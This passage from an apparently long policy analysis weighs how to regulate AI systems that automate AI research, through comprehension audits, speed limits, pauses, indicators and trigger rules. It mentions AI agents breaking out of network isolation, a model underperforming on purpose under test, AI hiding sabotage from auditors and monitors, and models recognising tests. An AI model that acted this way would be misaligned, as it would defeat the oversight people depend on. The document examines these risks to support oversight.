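Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which would examine the researchers, whereas most audits examine a model or a company's procedures. An independent auditor would pick a piece of finished research, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting would resemble the oral defence of a doctoral thesis.

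The auditor looks at everything that belongs to one result, which may be hundreds of code changes or the output of hundreds of agents. No single person has to understand all of it, but for each key aspect somebody responsible must. The required depth varies:

| Part of the work | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, the behaviour of the code, and how the work was done | Thorough understanding |
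| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity, and signs of proper care |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field in general understands |

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until someone fixes the problem. The team can appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

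This gives regulators a limit that adapts to the technology. A company could automate more work if it found better ways to explain AI-written work to its staff, but would have to slow down if they could no longer follow it. The limit would also catch the manager who approves the overnight winner without reading it.

The limit might bind soon. Bodkin and colleagues quote a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He puts Anthropic at step three, where people intervene only for exceptions, and says it is pushing towards step four, where Claude starts most of the agents. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This is what one would expect if reviewers were falling behind, though they may also have commented less because the code was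 cleaner and needed fewer corrections.

Sampling makes comprehension audits practical but limits what they can find. Auditors who examine 20 randomly chosen pieces of work are almost certain to find at least one failure if nobody understands 30% of the company's research. If nobody understands 5% of it, the chance falls to 64%. If an AI system has hidden sabotage in one piece of work out of a thousand, the auditors have a 2% chance of examining that piece, and even then the team may explain the visible part perfectly well. The audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are a poor defence against a deceptive model. Bodkin and colleagues see them as a complement to technical controls on untrustworthy models.

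The audits in the last row of the table of requirements have another limit. Nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do, so a team could pass an audit on a training method that gives the next model dangerous goals. No company is known to have tried these audits, and researchers might prepare for the questions without reading much more of the work. Still, studies of automation have found that people check more carefully when they feel accountable for a decision, so the prospect of an audit may help by itself.

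### Conditions on internal use and limits on speed

Stricter proposals would let companies automate research only under certain conditions. Chan and colleagues' examples include reliably monitoring the whole automated process and running some systems on networks with no outside connection, so that the systems cannot escape or leak secrets. They also propose pausing research jobs in data centres in emergencies.

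OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access when they broke into Hugging Face, so an isolation requirement needs regular tests by people trying to get out. A rule that a company must meet before internal use begins has the same difficulty as the state laws, because a model can pass gradually from an experiment to a tool everyone relies on. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research avoids part of this problem, because the end of a training run is easier to date than the start of extensive use. Further training after that date could make it unclear again.

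Another option from Chan and colleagues is to limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, which addresses speed directly. But a company knows how capable a model is only after training it. If a law allowed a rise of five points a quarter on a capabilities index and a new model scored ten points above the last, the regulator could not undo the training. It could forbid the company to use the model for another three months, so a speed limit would in practice work as a waiting period whose length depends on how much the model improved.

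The outcome would then depend on the score, and the company would gain from a low one. It could leave the model's best skills out of the test or postpone the last stage of training until after the test. The model might also do badly on purpose. GPT-6 Astra could do this when testers told it to.

Bodkin and colleagues mention an alternative by Lifland and colleagues (2026), who would cap the compute a company may spend on making models more capable and require a delay before it uses a new model for AI research. Compute is easier to count than capability, but a cap on it would not limit the software gains that drive a software-driven intelligence explosion. Officials would also have to judge which experiments aim at capability and which at safety, and many aim at both.

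### Pauses and international limits

With a general pause, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, no one has to decide which research counts as self-improvement. The bill's pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and officials wrote the rules. An administration that opposed AI could prolong the pause by hiring slowly. The pause would also stop companies from retraining an existing large model to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the final text made an exception.

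The pause would bind only companies under American law, so the bill makes it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and lets inspectors monitor the leading laboratories. He argues that the Chinese government has even more to fear from AI that escapes control, because it runs a more closed society. He may be right, but the Chinese government could still want to have the technology first.

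So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, which does not restrict anyone's research. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping began a dialogue on AI risks, and Axios reported that the United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents.

Chan and colleagues suggest that countries could build on these talks before any treaty exists by sharing incident reports, agreeing which early-warning signs to disclose, and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games. These steps require little trust between rival governments, but binding limits would first require reliable verification.

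They also advise countries to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. A clear warning might prevent a war caused by miscalculation. But deterrence requires much of the same information as a treaty. A government that cannot tell research from ordinary computing inside a foreign data centre might threaten a country that isn't scaling up automated research, or fail to detect one that is.

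## Observations that should change either conclusion

Supporters of regulating AI self-improvement by default and supporters of giving its risk low priority can both name observations that would count against their position. Naming them in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away an awkward result, but the two sides would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Fourteen indicators of automated research

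*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. These track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people review as much work as before, because AI may produce more work or take part in riskier decisions.

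| Indicator | What it measures | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | How well AI does tasks such as repeating a published experiment | Companies and outside testers | Answers leak into training data, and real research is messier |
| Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whoever runs the trial | The result depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
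| Sabotage drills | How often monitoring catches an AI system that testers told to sabotage research | The company | AI might never try this unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How often AI cheats, deceives or sabotages in a test | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given score takes each year | Mostly companies | Larger training runs can cause part of the gain |
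| Staff surveys | The speed-up that researchers report | The company | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | The company | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, reviewing AI's work and so on | The company | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-written code and analyses with faults, and the time taken to find them | The company | Nobody can count undiscovered faults |
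| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The company | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Research staff | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | The company; outsiders can estimate numbers from LinkedIn | Numbers may keep rising until people are no longer needed at all |
| Use of compute | The split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Customer demand also changes the split |
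| Compute's share of research spending | Money for chips compared with money for people | The company | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | The company | Staff may make exceptions or approve without looking |

Some of these figures would help a company's rivals, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect four of them in confidence, possibly as industry totals. The four are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute, and compute's share of spending. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide an acceleration at a single company.

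Many of the indicators measure how much work AI does, which the two sides hardly dispute. It would be more useful to measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. If it does, that would support the hope that defences will keep pace. There is some reason to expect safety research to speed up less, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

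Indicators can also be more informative in combination. If AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to have defects, the oversight gap is probably growing. If defects become rarer while the amount of human review stays the same, AI's work probably needs less oversight.

The indicators are weakest at giving early warning because most of them measure automation that has already happened, and a single task that still needs people could hold progress back until AI learns to do it. Suppose an indicator measures AI's share of a company's research, and AI does 90% of it instantly while people do the rest. If the indicator rises by only nine percentage points, to 99%, people have a tenth as much left to do, and research could become ten times as fast.

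### Experiments that would test the feedback loop

Indicators track what companies happen to do, so several causes usually change at once. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that change one cause at a time.

One experiment Ho and Whitfill propose would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with an old and a new algorithm, each on old and new data, and compare the four results. If most of the gain came from the data, they would think a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely.

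Another experiment would give researchers compute budgets of different sizes at random and measure how many useful improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many, a shortage of chips would be a poor reason to expect the loop to stall. If they found far fewer, the case for low priority would be stronger. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company spending that compute has about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. With those weights, cutting a team's compute to a tenth would reduce its effective research effort to about a fifth. If the supply of chips were fixed, the same weights would cut the returns to research effort to a third, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold for acceleration.

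Such an experiment would also help measure how well researchers' thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI, quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, knew of no good estimate of this.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Small runs can greatly underestimate an algorithm's advantage at larger scales. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a study which found that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. However, very small runs do predict some other results.

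Experiments will not settle everything, because testing an idea at full size takes as much compute as training a leading model, and very few organisations could do it. A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted the plan was feasible and thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. Comparing AI working alone with AI working alongside experts could provide some of that evidence. If AI alone does as well on a task, the experts no longer add much to it.

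### What each result would do to the two cases

| Observation | Case for default rules | Case for low priority | Seen by mid-November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays about twice as fast for two years while training compute grows at a constant rate | Stronger, even for limits on speed | Much weaker | Partly: for one year at one company, with a wide margin of error |
| The speed-up fades although AI does more of the research | Weaker for limits; little change for reporting | Stronger | No |
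| Small experiments fail to predict what works in large models | Weaker for limits on software research | Stronger, because chips would hold the loop back | Sometimes, as with the transformer |
| AI makes core contributions to training new models without people | Stronger, especially for oversight before internal use | Much weaker | Not in the public evidence, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will grow |
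| Oversight improves faster than capability | Weaker for limits | Stronger, because a fast loop could still be safe | Mixed: some newer models behave better, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor |
| A company discovers a serious internal incident late | Stronger for monitoring and incident reports | Weaker if it relies on companies to notice problems | Yes: after about ten weeks at OpenAI and seven months at Anthropic |

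The two-year period in the first row is a judgement, but some period is needed because a single good idea can also speed up progress for a while. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. A second year at the same pace would make such explanations even less plausible.

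A fading speed-up will be hard to recognise. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model until January, so a slower rise in its scores early in 2027 would not by itself show that returns are diminishing. Scores could also level off because the models have reached the maximum on the tests. Anyone citing a slowdown as evidence for low priority would first need to check that the company was still trying to go fast.

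### How far one report should move an opinion

Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing loop is forming at a leading company, and then learns that the company's progress has doubled in speed. How much this should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the news is if a loop is forming than if it isn't. If the chance of such news is 60% with a loop and 20% without one, the ratio is 3. In 100 situations like this, a loop would be forming in 20, and 12 of those would produce the news. Of the 80 without a loop, 16 would also produce it. The person's estimate should therefore rise from 20% to 12 in 28, or about 43%.

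Bayes' rule gives the same answer with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (20/80) × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Anyone who would become more worried if progress doubled must also become less worried if it did not. Under the same assumptions, a loop would be forming in 8 of the 72 cases without a doubling, so the probability should fall to 11%.

Two people who both put the chance of a loop at 20% can read METR's assessment of Anthropic and reach very different estimates. They might agree that a loop would have a 90% chance of producing a result like METR's. One thinks the chance without a loop would be 30%, so the ratio of the two chances is 3 and the estimate rises to 43%. The other suspects that the benchmarks exaggerate progress and that the earlier pace was unusually slow, and puts the chance without a loop at 75%, so the ratio is 1.2 and the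 estimate rises only to 23%.

This disagreement is harder to resolve because Anthropic redacted evidence that would help readers judge how easily the acceleration could have happened without a self-improvement loop.

People also start from different probabilities. Rodriguez reports that METR's findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improvement was further off. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast because he had already made the major ones. A reader who hardly changes their mind may think the evidence is weak, or may have already expected it.

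Counting the same evidence several times is an easy mistake. METR's assessment, Cotra's essay about it and the newspaper reports all draw on the same data. Someone who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise their probability from 20% to 87% instead of 43%.

### Designing a trigger rule

Chan and colleagues leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so legislators who write a trigger rule have to choose an indicator and the level at which the rule takes effect without an agreed definition of the event they fear.

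The trigger level has to allow for delay. Suppose that a company's figures are up to three months old when it reports them, an auditor needs two and a half months to check them, and the company then has two months to comply. The duty could then take effect up to seven and a half months after research reaches the trigger level. If legislators want safeguards in place by the time research is four times as fast as before, and the pace doubles every six months, they must set the trigger at about 1.7 times the earlier pace. That is close to METR's central estimate for Anthropic today, but the estimate is so uncertain that a trigger this low might go off by mistake or too late.

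A rule can apply sooner if it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold works this way. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

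A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. A legal duty that depended on what a released model can do would not yet apply to Anthropic, while one that depended on the company's expected pace would. But a company could try to avoid the second kind of duty by forecasting slower progress.

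A design that gives fewer false alarms tends to miss more real dangers. Five companies that report every quarter produce 100 reports in five years. Suppose a dangerous acceleration is beginning in 5 of those 100 cases, and an indicator detects it 80% of the time but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other 95. The table shows the results for one such indicator and for two whose errors are independent.

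| The duty takes effect when | Accelerations detected, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only indicator reaches its level | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Either of two indicators does | 4.8 | 18 | 21% |
| Both indicators do | 3.2 | 1 | 77% |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that how strict a duty is should depend on the number of warnings. One warning could trigger an inspection, since an unnecessary inspection does little damage. Two could require the company to stop using its newest model for research. Real indicators would do worse than the table suggests because their errors are not independent. A company that understates how much of its research is done by AI would probably distort several indicators at once.

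Someone also has to certify the reading, and most of the evidence will be confidential. If companies certify their own readings, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outside group can check such evidence only while the company grants access. A government auditor with a legal right to the data would not need the company's permission, but the government might pressure the auditor.

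An auditor can publish a reading without revealing the evidence. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. A law could go further and let the auditor publish the reading without the company's permission. It could also treat missing data as if the trigger level had been reached, so that a company would gain nothing by withholding figures.

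### Waiting for evidence without a duty to disclose it

Waiting for evidence before restricting research is reasonable if the evidence would arrive in time. At present it arrives mainly when companies choose to publish, outsiders notice an incident or employees speak out. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on automated research. METR's assessment exists because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold, but a company that stays private does not have to file one.

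Silence is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a company publishes its figures 80% of the time if no loop is forming, but only 40% of the time if one is, because it fears regulators. Silence is then three times as likely with a loop (60% against 20%), and should raise the estimated probability of a loop from 20% to 43%, just as the news of a doubling did. But if the company wants to impress investors, it may be more likely to publish when progress is fast. Silence would then be reassuring, but outsiders do not know which motive is stronger.

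Someone waiting for evidence could still oppose a duty to disclose if they expect public signs, such as a sudden jump in the quality of released models, to be enough. But companies use new models for research before releasing them, so these signs may come too late to act on. Others may believe that no plausible evidence would justify rules, which is a consistent position but a different one from waiting for evidence.

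People who favour low priority also have a reason to want disclosure. The best evidence for their view would be a speed-up that fades while the company is still trying to go faster, and the company would see this first. If it had to report only alarming figures, outsiders couldn't tell a fading speed-up from one it had stopped measuring.
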